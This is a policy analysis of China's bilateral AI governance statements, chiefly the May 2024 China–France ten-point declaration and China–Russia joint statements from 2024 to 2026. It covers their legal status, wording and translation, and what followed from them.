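# China's bilateral statements on AI governance, including the 2024 China–France joint declaration

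## What is a joint statement on AI, and what position does China bring to one?

A joint statement is a text that two governments agree on and publish together, usually at the end of a visit or summit. Since 2024, China has used such statements to set out positions on artificial intelligence (AI) with individual countries. The fullest is the ten-point declaration on AI and global governance that China and France issued in May 2024, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Paris. China and Russia have instead included passages on AI in long statements that cover many other subjects.

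China is the main rival of the United States in advanced AI, and its government publishes a great deal about the technology on its own. A joint statement differs from a speech or white paper because another government had to accept every line. Comparing several joint statements shows what China will agree to with one partner but not with another.

### Kinds of text, and when they bind

After a meeting, each government normally issues a readout, its own account of what happened. The other side has not agreed to the wording, and two readouts of the same conversation can differ even about which subjects came up. Governments sometimes agree on an outcome but publish separate versions of it. A promise is probably shared if it appears in both versions. Otherwise, it is the claim of the government that published it. A treaty is a written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever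 its title, so a joint statement could in principle be one.

The leading case on that possibility arose after Turkey began in 1973 to license oil exploration in parts of the Aegean seabed that Greece regarded as its own. The two prime ministers met in Brussels on 31 May 1975 and gave the press a joint communiqué, neither signed nor initialled, recording that they had "decided" that the International Court in The Hague should resolve the seabed question. A year later Greece sued Turkey there, arguing that the communiqué was Turkey's consent to the case. Turkey answered that a joint communiqué is not an international agreement, and that if it were, Turkey would have had to ratify it.

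In the *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf Case* (1978), the International Court of Justice said it knew of no rule that would stop a joint communiqué from being a binding agreement to go to court. It looked at the text's actual terms and the circumstances in which Greece and Turkey drew it up, and found by twelve votes to two that it had no jurisdiction. Before the Brussels meeting, Turkey had offered only to submit the dispute jointly, under a special agreement defining the questions, and the judges saw no sign that it had changed its mind. The communiqué also brought forward a meeting of experts, which fits badly with an unconditional promise to appear in court, and Greece's later diplomatic notes still described a special agreement as "necessary". The Court expressly left open what other effects the communiqué might have, so the case does not establish that communiqués never bind.

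China has itself argued that joint statements can create legal obligations. When the Philippines began an arbitration over the South China Sea in 2013, China refused to take part but published a position paper. It argued that the Philippines was obliged to settle the dispute by negotiation under a 2002 declaration with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and bilateral texts, including joint statements with Manila. The tribunal unanimously rejected this argument. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Renders Award on Jurisdiction and Admissibility* (2015), it held that the 2002 declaration was a political agreement without legal force and reached the same conclusion about the joint statements. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has declared the award in the case null and void.

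Government lawyers keep lists of the wording that suits treaties and non-binding texts. Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade publishes one in *Australia's practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*. Australian drafters reserve "shall", "agree" and "obligations" for treaties, and use "will", "decide" and "commitments" in non-binding texts, among which the department counts joint statements. The list reflects one country's practice, and the department treats the participants' intention as paramount, but it is a fair guide to how government lawyers read such texts.

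Joint statements often use the verbs "agree", "are committed to" and "support". Two governments that "agree that AI brings opportunities and risks" have recorded a shared opinion, which no later conduct could breach, even though "agree" looks like the strongest of the three verbs and signals a treaty in Australian usage. "Are committed to" announces an intention, usually with no date or measure attached. "Support" is weaker still, because it tends to refer to somebody else's work, such as a UN process, and a government can honour it by not obstructing that work. A lawyer looking for an obligation would want wording like "each side shall notify the other within thirty days", plus evidence that both governments meant to bind themselves.

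A text without legal force can still matter. According to the UK Parliament's guide to procedure, non-treaty instruments carry political commitments that may be significant, sometimes financially, and ministers need not notify Parliament of them. If one party breaks such a commitment, the other's usual response is to cite the text.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

China entered its 2024 negotiations with a prepared position. Xi had announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Days later, China's UN ambassador sent it to the Secretary-General with a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The initiative is not binding on any country, including China. The official English version, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance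 Initiative* (2023), has a short preamble and eleven proposals, ten of which begin with "We should".

Its central political claim is that every state, whatever its size, strength or system of government, should have "equal rights" to develop and use AI. China opposes drawing ideological lines, forming exclusive groups to hold other countries back, and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The text names no country, but the complaint closely fits US restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China, which had been in place since October 2022. In the same proposal, China also favours sharing AI knowledge and releasing the technology as open source.

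On sovereignty, China asks suppliers of AI products to obey the laws of the countries they supply. It also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". This wording is broad enough to cover a faked video in an election campaign, and a government that censors political speech could stretch it to cover a foreign chatbot that answers political questions freely.

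In its one-sentence military proposal, China says that all countries, "especially major countries", should take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. It does not name any weapon or propose any prohibition.

The proposal's wording on the United Nations is looser than one might expect, given that China presents itself as the UN's champion in AI governance. China supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" on establishing an international institution to govern AI, but the text does not include the phrase "central role" or specify whether the institution would be a UN body. In the same proposal, China asks for a greater voice for developing countries and for help in closing the gap in their AI capacity.

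Much of the rest could appear in a European or American policy paper. China wants AI to serve human wellbeing and to help with climate change and biodiversity. It proposes testing systems according to their level of risk, keeping AI "always" under human control, protecting personal data, avoiding discrimination, reviewing the ethics of research, and using AI tools to manage AI risks. It wants international rules to develop gradually and by consensus, "with full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". This last condition lets each government decide what the shared principles require at home.

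Chinese standards bodies wrote an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 with the stated purpose of implementing the Initiative, and issued a second version in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, judge that the second version is mainly a roadmap for Chinese regulators and developers and lays no groundwork for a specific international agreement. China also launched an "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative" at the UN that September, but Sheehan and Singer call it relatively vague.

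### What China had accepted in wider company

Two weeks after Xi's announcement, China joined a text with a different emphasis, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Representatives of the European Union and 28 countries, including China, France and the United States, attended the summit on 1–2 November 2023. New Zealand joined the declaration a year later. It covers "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The participants recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse or loss of control, and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop domestic policies, while accepting that national approaches may differ.

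It is uncertain how much China's signature reflects its own fears about AI. Sheehan (2024) points out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that the declaration placed no new requirements on anyone, and that Chinese officials had repeatedly worried about exclusion from international rule-making. Signing kept China involved in that rule-making whether or not its leaders shared the declaration's concern about AI.

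Two UN General Assembly resolutions on AI followed in 2024, one led by the United States and the other by China. Neither is legally binding, but governments drafting later statements have cited them. The Assembly adopted both without a vote because no state, including China and the United States, requested one.

The United States led the earlier resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (resolution 78/265), adopted on 21 March 2024. More than 120 other states backed it, according to UN DESA's notice *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. The text, which the document archive AGORA reproduces as *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024), covers only non-military AI. It links the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" to respect for human rights and calls on states to give up AI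 systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. It also calls on states to encourage risk testing before systems go into use and, where feasible, labels for AI-generated content. It says developing countries should receive money, training and technology, the last "on mutually agreed terms".

China proposed the July resolution (78/311), the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). Capacity-building means helping developing countries get the skills, computing power and data that AI requires. More than 140 countries co-sponsored the text, according to China Daily's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). The Assembly encouraged richer states to offer training, joint laboratories and technology transfer, again on mutually agreed terms, and asked the Secretary-General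 to report on the difficulties developing countries face.

Comparing the July text with the Initiative gives an idea of how negotiation changes China's opening position. "Equal rights" to develop AI became "equal opportunities", and the attack on monopolies and coercive measures became a milder call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". The July text omits sovereignty and human control, and excludes military AI from its scope. China also accepted American language, as the text reaffirms the March resolution and repeats both "safe, secure and trustworthy" and the commitment to human rights. It gives the United Nations a "central and coordinating role" only in international development cooperation, which is much narrower than AI governance.

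In New York, China co-founded a "Group of Friends" of AI capacity-building. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #21* reported the group's second meeting.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security". In English, "safety" usually means preventing accidents and unintended harm, and "security" means protection against hostile acts. Sheehan explains that the meaning of *anquan* depends on context, and that in Chinese policy it ranges from loss of control over powerful systems to cybersecurity and the policing of politically sensitive content. Some translators write "safety/security" when they cannot tell which is meant.

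The official English of the Initiative shows how much the choice between "safety" and "security" matters. It never uses the words "safe" or "safety". It says AI should be "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable", and countries should put equal emphasis on "development and security". One proposal makes "social security" a precondition for developing AI, which English readers will take to mean pensions, although the Chinese phrase means the safety of society. If the translators had used "safety" throughout, the document would sound much closer to the Bletchley Declaration, with no change to the Chinese.

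Analysts disagree about what *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", means in Chinese AI policy. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge whose English version promises "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, saw the pledge as a sign of surprising consensus with foreign developers on safeguards. Alex Colville of the China Media Project thinks this reading is too hopeful. In *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), he points to Chinese AI *anquan* standards, issued in March 2025, that ten of those companies had worked on. The standards require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and the first risks listed are violations of "core socialist values".

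Colville is right about the priorities. Sheehan and Singer largely concede that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they do not expect that to change. But the September 2025 framework, which appeared after Colville wrote, also covers the risks that AI could help people make biological and chemical weapons or escape human control, and its drafters suggest "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Because Chinese policy puts censorship and catastrophe prevention under the same heading, a foreign government that signs a sentence about AI "safety" may mean only catastrophe prevention, while the Chinese version of the sentence can cover both.

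Context can sometimes show which meaning is intended. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for oversight systems to ensure the *anquan* of AI, which the party's translators rendered as "safety". Sheehan checked that translation against the surrounding text. The call appears in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety, disaster relief and biological hazards, and the document covers AI-generated content elsewhere. He concluded that the word here referred to large-scale dangers to the public, not censorship, though which dangers remained unclear.

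## What did China and France agree in May 2024, and what came of it?

Xi Jinping made a state visit to France from 5 to 7 May 2024, in the sixtieth year of diplomatic relations between the two countries. He and President Emmanuel Macron issued four joint statements, on the Middle East, on biodiversity and the oceans, on farming, and on AI and global governance. *Highlights of the four joint statements released by China and France* (Zhao, 2024) lists the main promises in each.

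AI was not the main business of the visit. The French Treasury's account of the talks lists the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East first, then trade, people-to-people exchanges, climate, biodiversity and the finances of vulnerable countries. It singles out one of the four joint statements, the one on farming. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) counted 18 new agreements between government agencies, and its examples, which range from aviation to small businesses, do not include AI.

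The joint declaration on AI has a preamble and ten numbered points. The full Chinese text is in Kankanews' *中华人民共和国和法兰西共和国关于人工智能和全球治理的联合声明* (2024). In the preamble, the presidents say they are building on the joint statement of 7 April 2023, which closed Macron's visit to China that spring. Global Times' *China, France release joint declaration on AI governance, agreeing to work closer* (2024) calls the new text an "add-on" to that statement. The preamble also covers development finance, saying that China will keep attending, "at an appropriate level", the follow-up committee of a summit that France hosted in June 2023 on finance for poorer countries. China also promises to "seriously study", though not to join, the Paris Pact for People and the Planet, which came out of that summit.

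### The ten points

The opening points are general. China and France agree that AI has a key role in development and innovation, and that it is crucial to promote its "development and *anquan*" (a word that covers both safety and security) through "appropriate" international governance. In point 2 they commit to "effective measures" against AI's potential and actual risks, but name neither the measures nor the risks. Both had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to catastrophic harm, six months earlier, but they did not reuse that wording here.

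In point 3, the two governments call for international governance that is flexible enough for a fast-moving technology and protects personal data and the rights of certain people, though translations differ on which people. In point 4, they call for "interoperability" between AI governance frameworks, which roughly means that the rules of one system should work alongside those of another. They want to build on UN work, and cite as examples the Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a panel of experts, and the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency.

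The declaration mentions neither the American-led General Assembly resolution on AI, adopted less than seven weeks earlier, nor China's own Global AI Governance Initiative. However, the AI systems that China and France promise to promote closely resemble the "safe, secure and trustworthy" ones in the resolution. The closest the declaration comes to the Initiative is "AI for good", a slogan used by both the Initiative and the UN's telecommunications agency.

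Point 5 joins "sovereignty" and "fundamental rights" in one phrase. One would expect China to use the word "sovereignty", but France probably gave up nothing by accepting it, since each government could give the word its own meaning. Macron has made sovereignty and strategic autonomy the centre of his AI policy, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. He means Europe's capacity to build and run its own AI. In the Initiative, China was more concerned with foreigners using AI to interfere in a country's internal affairs.

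Point 6 has the most practical lines. China and France welcome international efforts on AI, naming the Bletchley Declaration. China says it is willing to take part in the AI summit France was to host in 2025 "and its preparatory work", and invites France to the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai. Point 7 covers cyber threats. The two governments connect AI to the UN's framework for responsible state behaviour online, a set of largely voluntary norms, and agree to help other countries, especially developing ones, strengthen their defences.

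Under point 8 of the declaration, every country's development and use of AI must conform to the purposes and principles of the UN Charter. "Must" is the firmest verb in the declaration, but the requirement adds little because the Charter already binds both countries whatever technology they use. The rest of the point is about closing the digital divide, improving developing countries' AI capabilities, and using AI for climate and biodiversity protection, farming, education and health.

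In point 9 the two governments worry that AI makes it harder to protect the diversity of languages and cultures, and call for online content that is "accessible, visible and discoverable". It is unclear what China, which blocks many foreign websites, thought this would require of it. In point 10 the two governments say they are "thinking critically" about AI's effect on work, so as to gain from it while guarding against risks to workers.

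Little is public about how the two sides drafted the declaration. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a member of the UN advisory body mentioned in point 4, helped draft it, according to Digital Watch's *China and France issued joint statement on AI governance*. He said the text reflected alignment on ethics, safety, security and governance "at a fundamental level", and laid a foundation for practical cooperation. As one of the drafters, he has reason to speak well of the text, and his comment does not show who proposed which line.

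Points 9 and 10 do appear to reflect French priorities. *France’s AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) describes a report by a government-appointed French commission. The commission largely dismissed the dangers of the most advanced models as hype and wanted more attention to the concentration of power over AI, disruption of work, and the erasure of languages and cultures. Work and languages each have their own point in the declaration. Concentration of power does not, although China had complained of "technological monopolies" in the Initiative and might have welcomed its inclusion.

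### Two passages in translation

The English text of the declaration differs slightly between news agencies. Point 1 is about "the development and security of AI" in Xinhua's *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024), but "the development and safety of AI" in Agence Europe's *France and China want to continue their cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024). Both are fair translations of the Chinese word *anquan*. The French word *sécurité* has a similar range. The Élysée, the French president's office, used only *sécurité* in the French title of its *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). English translators therefore have to choose between two meanings that diplomats working in Chinese and French can leave open.

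The translators were not consistent either. In point 4, the two countries promise AI that is *anquan*, reliable and trustworthy. Global Times translated *anquan* as "secure", Zhao's summary for China Daily used "safe", and Xinhua apparently used "safe, secure", although it had used "security" in point 1. Reading an official Chinese position into any one of these translations would be a mistake.

The surrounding Chinese text is a better guide to the word's meaning. In point 5 the word is part of the stock phrase "international security and stability". In point 6 it describes the aim of efforts such as the Bletchley Declaration, so it most naturally means "safety". Point 1 has no such context, so France could take it as agreement about dangerous AI systems, while China could take it to include control of the content AI systems produce.

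Point 3 is unclear about whose rights governance should protect. The Chinese literally refers to "AI users" and "users whose works are used by AI", and Global Times translates it almost word for word. Xinhua has "users mobilizing AI or whose productions are mobilized by AI", which reads like a literal translation from French. The purpose seems to be to give some protection to writers, artists and others whose material goes into AI systems. But all these versions call the protected people "users", though a novelist whose book goes into an AI system may never have used one. "Works" (*zuopin*) is also the term in Chinese copyright law, whereas "productions" could include a social media post. No version addresses whether an AI developer needs a rights-holder's permission, or owes them payment, before training a model on a book. Zhao's summary keeps the flexibility in point 3 but omits the protections.

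### What the two governments left out

The declaration does not cover military AI, which China had addressed in one sentence of the Initiative. It also does not cover export controls, and it omits China's earlier complaint about "unilateral coercive measures". China and France did not agree to test advanced models or to warn each other of accidents. They created no standing body, set no timetable beyond the two conferences, and offered no money, including for the developing countries they said they wanted to help.

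China and France were more specific in their farming statement from the same visit than in the AI declaration. In the farming statement, France backs China's entry into the International Organization of Vine and Wine in 2024, and both countries welcome a signed administrative agreement on growing grapes and making wine.

### Shanghai, Paris and Beijing

The two invitations are therefore the easiest promises to check. The Shanghai conference opened on 4 July 2024. Premier Li Qiang offered to work with other countries so that AI would serve global development, according to China Daily's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024). It is unclear whether France took up its invitation, or at what level.

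The conference produced its own text, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024). Its English version calls for "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness" in AI. These are apparently the same four qualities as in the Initiative, whose official English used "secure" instead of "safety". Chinese officials may have begun to prefer "safety" for foreign readers, or the two texts may have had different translators.

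On China's side of the exchange, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10–11 February 2025 as Xi's special representative, according to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025). The Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2025) reported that China and around 60 other countries signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

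The joint declaration contributed only modestly to China's presence at the Paris summit, because China had already attended the Bletchley summit and had good reasons of its own to keep taking part. It did give China an early claim to a role in the preparations. China also gained a little from the Paris statement. In the English text on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada, the participants, including some sixty governments, look forward to China's 2025 World AI Conference as one of the next "milestones" in AI, alongside events in Kigali and Thailand.

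The Paris statement includes some of what was missing in 2024. In the French text on the Gendarmerie nationale website, the signatories say they want to avoid concentration in the AI market, and a footnote limits the statement to civilian uses. The 2024 declaration does not mention military AI, but it has no such limit on its scope.

Macron returned to China for a state visit on 3–5 December 2025, and the two presidents issued another text on global governance, the *Joint Statement Between the People's Republic of China and the French Republic* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Its preamble lists the AI declaration among the earlier texts it builds on and dates it 7 May 2024, a day after the Chinese press reported its release. The five points that follow cover the United Nations, trade and the G20, China's Global Governance Initiative (which is broader than the similarly named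 AI initiative), the world economy, and the summits each country would host in 2026, and none of them mentions AI.

According to the Chinese ministry's account of their conversation, which MLex summarises in *China, France eye closer cooperation on digital trade, new energy, AI* (2025), Xi named AI as an area for cooperation and Macron was willing to work together on AI governance. A China–France text on nuclear energy from the same month, which GMT8 Press reproduces, is a little more concrete. Under it, the two sides will explore "the possibility" of new joint projects, with the application of AI as one of three suggested fields.

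The May 2024 AI declaration seems not to have led to a working group like the one China and France have on climate. That group is based on joint climate statements the two countries issued in March and December 2025, and it first met in Beijing on 20 May 2026, according to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *France-China Working Group on Addressing Climate and Environmental Challenges* (2026).

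The latest high-level talks change little about this. Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, met Macron's diplomatic adviser, Emmanuel Bonne, in Datong on 10 October 2026. Xinhua's *La Chine et la France tiennent leur 28e dialogue stratégique* (2026) reported that Wang listed AI, advanced manufacturing and green development among the newer fields in which China wants to cooperate. According to the Chinese ministry's account, Bonne's reply mentioned the internet and new technologies, farming, nuclear energy and space. The meeting ended without new industrial contracts or dates for joint investments, according to *Chiny i Francja* (2026), from the Polish news site Wiedza o Chinach.

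### Why sign it?

If so little was to come of the declaration, the two governments must have wanted it for other reasons. China may have wanted to draw France away from the United States. Brookings' *Xi's visit exposes fault lines in European unity* (2024) makes that argument about the visit as a whole, without discussing AI. It argues that Xi encourages Macron's talk of European "strategic autonomy" because he hopes Europe will turn from the United States towards China, whereas Europeans use the term to mean a stronger Europe within the same alliance. It adds that Xi wanted to show the Chinese public that European leaders still received him with honour.

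The wording of the AI declaration gives this theory only weak support. A text meant to divide France from its allies would surely have used the grievances that Paris and Beijing shared. French experts suspected the United States of using concerns about AI risk to protect its own companies, and China had been complaining about monopolies and chip restrictions. The ten points include none of this, and in them the two governments praise a declaration that Britain had organised with strong American support. The split at the Paris summit nine months later is also poor evidence, because Washington and London chose not to sign, while dozens of other governments signed alongside China.

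A declaration with a major Western government had value for China even without a hostile line in it. Trivium China's *Safe AI in the City of Lights* (2024) places the text in a wider campaign and describes China as "all about collaborating on AI governance these days". A country that fears exclusion from international rule-making benefits from being seen as a partner in it, and China also benefited from the promise of a role in preparing the next summit.

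France needed participants for its AI summit. Pouget argues that it also wanted to resist the American and British habit of treating AI mainly as a security problem, which French experts thought would entrench the big American companies. Macron instead promoted openness, innovation and a European "third way" between the United States and China. Pouget cites the joint declaration as evidence that China finds France "more reliable and less judgmental" than Washington or Brussels. The declaration also suited Macron's view of France as a "power of balances", which the Atlantic Council describes as a country that keeps talking to Beijing while asserting its independence from the United States.

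CEPA observes that Macron names both the United States and China as Europe's main competitors in AI but leaves more room for working with the Americans. Wong (2026), in *Is Emmanuel Macron's Neo-Gaullism on China Substantive or Performative?*, finds that Macron's December 2025 visit to China strengthened trade, investment and scientific ties but brought few breakthroughs on advanced technology transfer, which he attributes partly to Beijing's own caution.

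French priorities have since moved towards the most advanced AI models, a subject the 2024 text avoided. In the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, the Élysée published a commitment by policymakers, researchers and developers to establish a common framework for evaluating these models and managing their risks. The Call also describes progress on incident reporting and verification as urgent. The earlier efforts it credits include the G7's work on AI, the safety commitments companies made in Seoul and a UN Security Council meeting, but not the declaration with China.

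## What have China and Russia agreed on AI, and how does it differ from the French text?

On 16 May 2024, ten days after the joint declaration with France, Xi and President Vladimir Putin agreed a joint statement that includes passages on AI. It marked seventy-five years of diplomatic relations during Putin's state visit to Beijing, and covers subjects from soybeans to the Korean Peninsula. The two countries' UN ambassadors sent it to the Secretary-General with their *Letter dated 4 June 2024 from the Permanent Representatives of China* (Fu and Nebenzia, 2024), and the UN published an English translation.

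AI takes up two paragraphs of the China–Russia statement and one item in its list of economic projects. The two countries agreed to set up "regular consultation mechanisms" on AI and open-source technology, to coordinate their positions when international bodies discuss AI rules, and to support each other's AI conferences. They also agreed to cooperate against cybersecurity risks, including those related to AI. They favoured the "proper handling" of military AI, without explaining what that means. Russia welcomed China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and China welcomed Russia's proposed guidelines for governing AI.

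In their most pointed sentence on AI, China and Russia oppose the use of "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to "maliciously obstruct" other countries' AI or to block the global AI supply chain. They do not name the United States there, but elsewhere in the statement they accuse it by name of undermining strategic stability and trying to contain them both.

The two AI paragraphs are in the part of the statement on nuclear weapons, terrorism and information security. The UN's translators used the phrase "development, security and governance" of AI, and "security" is a more natural choice than "safety" in that context. Only the economic item mentions AI in a commercial context, alongside software and video games.

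### The two texts compared

| Subject | China and France, May 2024 | China and Russia, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Build on UN work, including UNESCO's ethics recommendation | Support AI exchanges at the UN and in several other bodies |
| Developing countries | Improve their AI capabilities and close the digital divide | Strengthen cooperation on capacity-building |
| Cyber risks | Use the UN's existing framework and help others with their defences | Cooperate on AI-related risks; seek new rules for states |
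| Personal data and works used by AI | Protect them | Not in the AI clauses |
| Fundamental rights | Mentioned together with sovereignty | Not in the AI clauses |
| Work, languages and cultures | One point on each theme | Not in the AI clauses |
| Bletchley Declaration | Welcomed | Not mentioned |
| Supply chains | Not mentioned | Oppose monopolies and coercive measures |
| Military AI | Not mentioned | "Proper handling" |
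| Regular consultations | None | Agreed |

Some of these gaps are easy to explain. Russia did not take part in the Bletchley summit, so it had no reason to praise the summit's declaration. The French text is wholly about AI and global governance, whereas the Russian text also covers subjects such as pork exports and lunar exploration, so an omission from the Russian text is weaker evidence of disagreement.

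The two texts also differ on the subjects they share. China and France cited particular pieces of UN work, whereas China and Russia listed the UN alongside the International Telecommunication Union, the International Organization for Standardization, the BRICS group of emerging economies and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian security and economic bloc. China and Russia are leading members of the last two, to which France does not belong.

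On cyber risks, China and France linked AI to the UN's largely voluntary norms for state behaviour online, while China and Russia called for a new code of conduct for states, backed in particular by "universal legal instruments". These positions are compatible, because a government can follow voluntary norms while asking for a treaty. But the French text alone does not indicate that China wanted new law.

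### One position or several?

China may have adapted its position to each partner, or it may have brought the same position to both and each partner took what it liked. One way to test this is to compare both texts with the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had published seven months earlier. If China had one position, most of what it agreed with France and Russia should already be in the Initiative.

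Much of what China agreed on AI with Russia and France was already in its Global AI Governance Initiative. The complaint in the Russian statement that monopolies and coercive measures disrupt supply chains repeats the Initiative's wording. The Initiative also has a sentence on military AI, favours open source, and includes counterparts to the French points on personal data, climate and biodiversity. The French declaration omits the supply-chain complaint, but China had not given it up, since it signed the statement with Russia ten days later.

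Partners evidently added points of their own as well as leaving out some of China's. The French points on work, on languages and on people whose works go into AI systems have no counterpart in the Initiative, and at least the first two match what French experts had been asking for. Russia had its own guidelines to promote, and China welcomed them in return for Russia's welcome of the Initiative.

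China seems to have a fairly stable position, to be relaxed about what each partner omits, and to accept additions that require few concessions. But neither government has published its drafts. The published text would be the same whether France struck out a line on supply chains (selection by France) or China never offered it because it knew France would refuse (adaptation by China).

Later agreements with Russia also show that some of the differences between the 2024 French and Russian texts had little to do with which country China was dealing with. In May 2026, China and Russia agreed to share experience on protecting intellectual property as AI develops. In October 2026, they said they wanted to promote AI systems that are *anquan* and trustworthy, a phrase close to the one China had used with France.

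### Hegemony and the United Nations, 2025–2026

Putin and Xi signed their next big joint statement in Moscow on 8 May 2025. They supported a "central role" for the UN in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China, Russia support UN's central role in AI governance* (2025), and stressed respect for national sovereignty, each country's laws and the UN Charter. This was firmer support for the UN than in China's own Initiative, which does not use the phrase "central role". The condition about sovereignty matters just as much, because it keeps regulatory power with national governments.

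The statement also opposes AI becoming a tool of "hegemony", the usual word in Chinese and Russian diplomacy for American dominance, and supports China's plan for AI capacity-building. Backer (2025) reproduces the statement's Chinese title and text in *Joint Statement of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation*. In 2024 the two governments had objected to specific conduct, namely obstructing other countries' AI and blocking supplies. The newer complaint is about a country's purpose in using AI, which is harder to define or disprove.

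They repeated it on 20 May 2026, when Putin was again in Beijing. In the English text in Friends of Socialist China's *China and Russia agree joint statement on Further Strengthening Comprehensive Strategic Cooperation*, the two countries oppose "some countries" using AI as a geopolitical tool to keep a hegemonic position. An advocacy group posted this text, which is a machine translation of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's version, so its exact wording may be unreliable. The English version of TASS's *Russia, China oppose use of AI by individual countries to maintain dominance* has "a dominant position", which sounds less ideological, but the complaint is the same.

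The main AI clause of the 2026 statement drops the 2024 sentence on monopolies and the AI supply chain, although China and Russia condemn elsewhere in the statement sanctions and attempts to hold back other countries' technology. The clause also omits the capacity-building plan. Russia instead welcomed China's initiative to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization.

### Military AI

Chinese and Russian diplomats discussed military AI in Beijing in early 2024, before their presidents wrote of its "proper handling". In May 2026 the presidents went further, again saying, according to TASS, that they meant to cooperate on military uses of AI, both bilaterally and in international forums.

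The pledge could mean building weapons together or agreeing what to say about them in negotiations. Lozinskaya (2026), writing for the Asia Society Policy Institute, calls it alarming and connects it with the two countries' growing military cooperation. In the same statement, China and Russia promised to expand joint exercises and air and sea patrols.

The fuller text at least partly supports a narrower reading. China and Russia give an example that TASS leaves out: the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Governments meet in that group, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to discuss possible limits on such weapons, not to develop them. The presidents also mentioned a bilateral framework but gave no example of what they would do in it. The clause identifies no weapon,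 joint project or date.

China accepts some military use of AI. According to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), Shen told a UN meeting in June 2026 that the military use of AI had become an "irreversible trend" and spoke of using it responsibly. His remarks are consistent with the "prudent and responsible attitude" in the 2023 Initiative, and with coordinating positions with Russia on what "responsible" should mean. They do not rule out closer technical cooperation with Russia.

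### The prime ministers' work

The practical arrangements come from the two countries' prime ministers, who meet every year and oversee a network of commissions and subcommittees. In August 2024, three months after the presidents promised regular consultations, China and Russia announced an AI working group. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, the group's purpose is to exchange experience and good practice on regulating and applying AI.

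A working group on AI was still part of this network in October 2026, when Premier Li Qiang met Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin in St Petersburg. Their joint communiqué, which Xinhua published in full in Chinese, is much more specific about AI than any of the presidents' statements. The two governments agreed to:

- align and recognise each other's standards in several industries, AI among them, and develop international standards together, under an action plan between their standards agencies;
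- write and approve operating rules for an expert committee on AI cooperation, within the working group;
- hold an international academic conference on AI in China in 2027;
- support joint research projects, a joint training plan for AI engineers and scholars, and an international school of machine learning;
- run pilot projects in federated learning for industry, environmental protection and medicine.

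Federated learning trains a shared model without pooling the data. A hospital in Moscow and one in Shanghai could each train the model on its own patients' records and exchange only the resulting changes to the model. This suits two governments that want to cooperate without sending their data abroad.

Standards may be the most important item. A technical standard can determine how companies test an AI system or document its training data, and buyers and regulators often adopt it without much public debate. If China and Russia submit joint drafts to international standards bodies, other countries will be able to see them carrying out their 2024 promise to coordinate positions. The communiqué does not name the AI standards they have in mind.

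The two prime ministers were more cautious about regulation. Each country will regulate AI under its own laws, and they will exchange information about policies and legislation. The Russian parliamentary newspaper *Parlamentskaya Gazeta* mentioned this exchange of experience in its headline. Neither country has to change its rules, and each can decide what content an *anquan* and trustworthy system may produce.

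The relationship is also uneven. Representatives of Russian government departments will study China's experience with civilian AI under the communiqué, starting with an exchange in 2027, but the communiqué includes no plan for Chinese officials to study Russia's. Lozinskaya reports that after the May summit Moscow hoped to run its flagship AI model on Chinese chips, which could make Russia dependent on China. The communiqué's chapter on science and technology includes no promise to supply chips or computing power.

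### What they have carried out

China and Russia have, at least formally, kept the promise of regular consultation. They created a working group within months and were still giving it tasks two years later, whereas the French declaration seems to have produced nothing similar on AI. It is less clear what the group has achieved. In October 2026 its expert committee still needed operating rules, and the conference and first exchange of officials were set for 2027.

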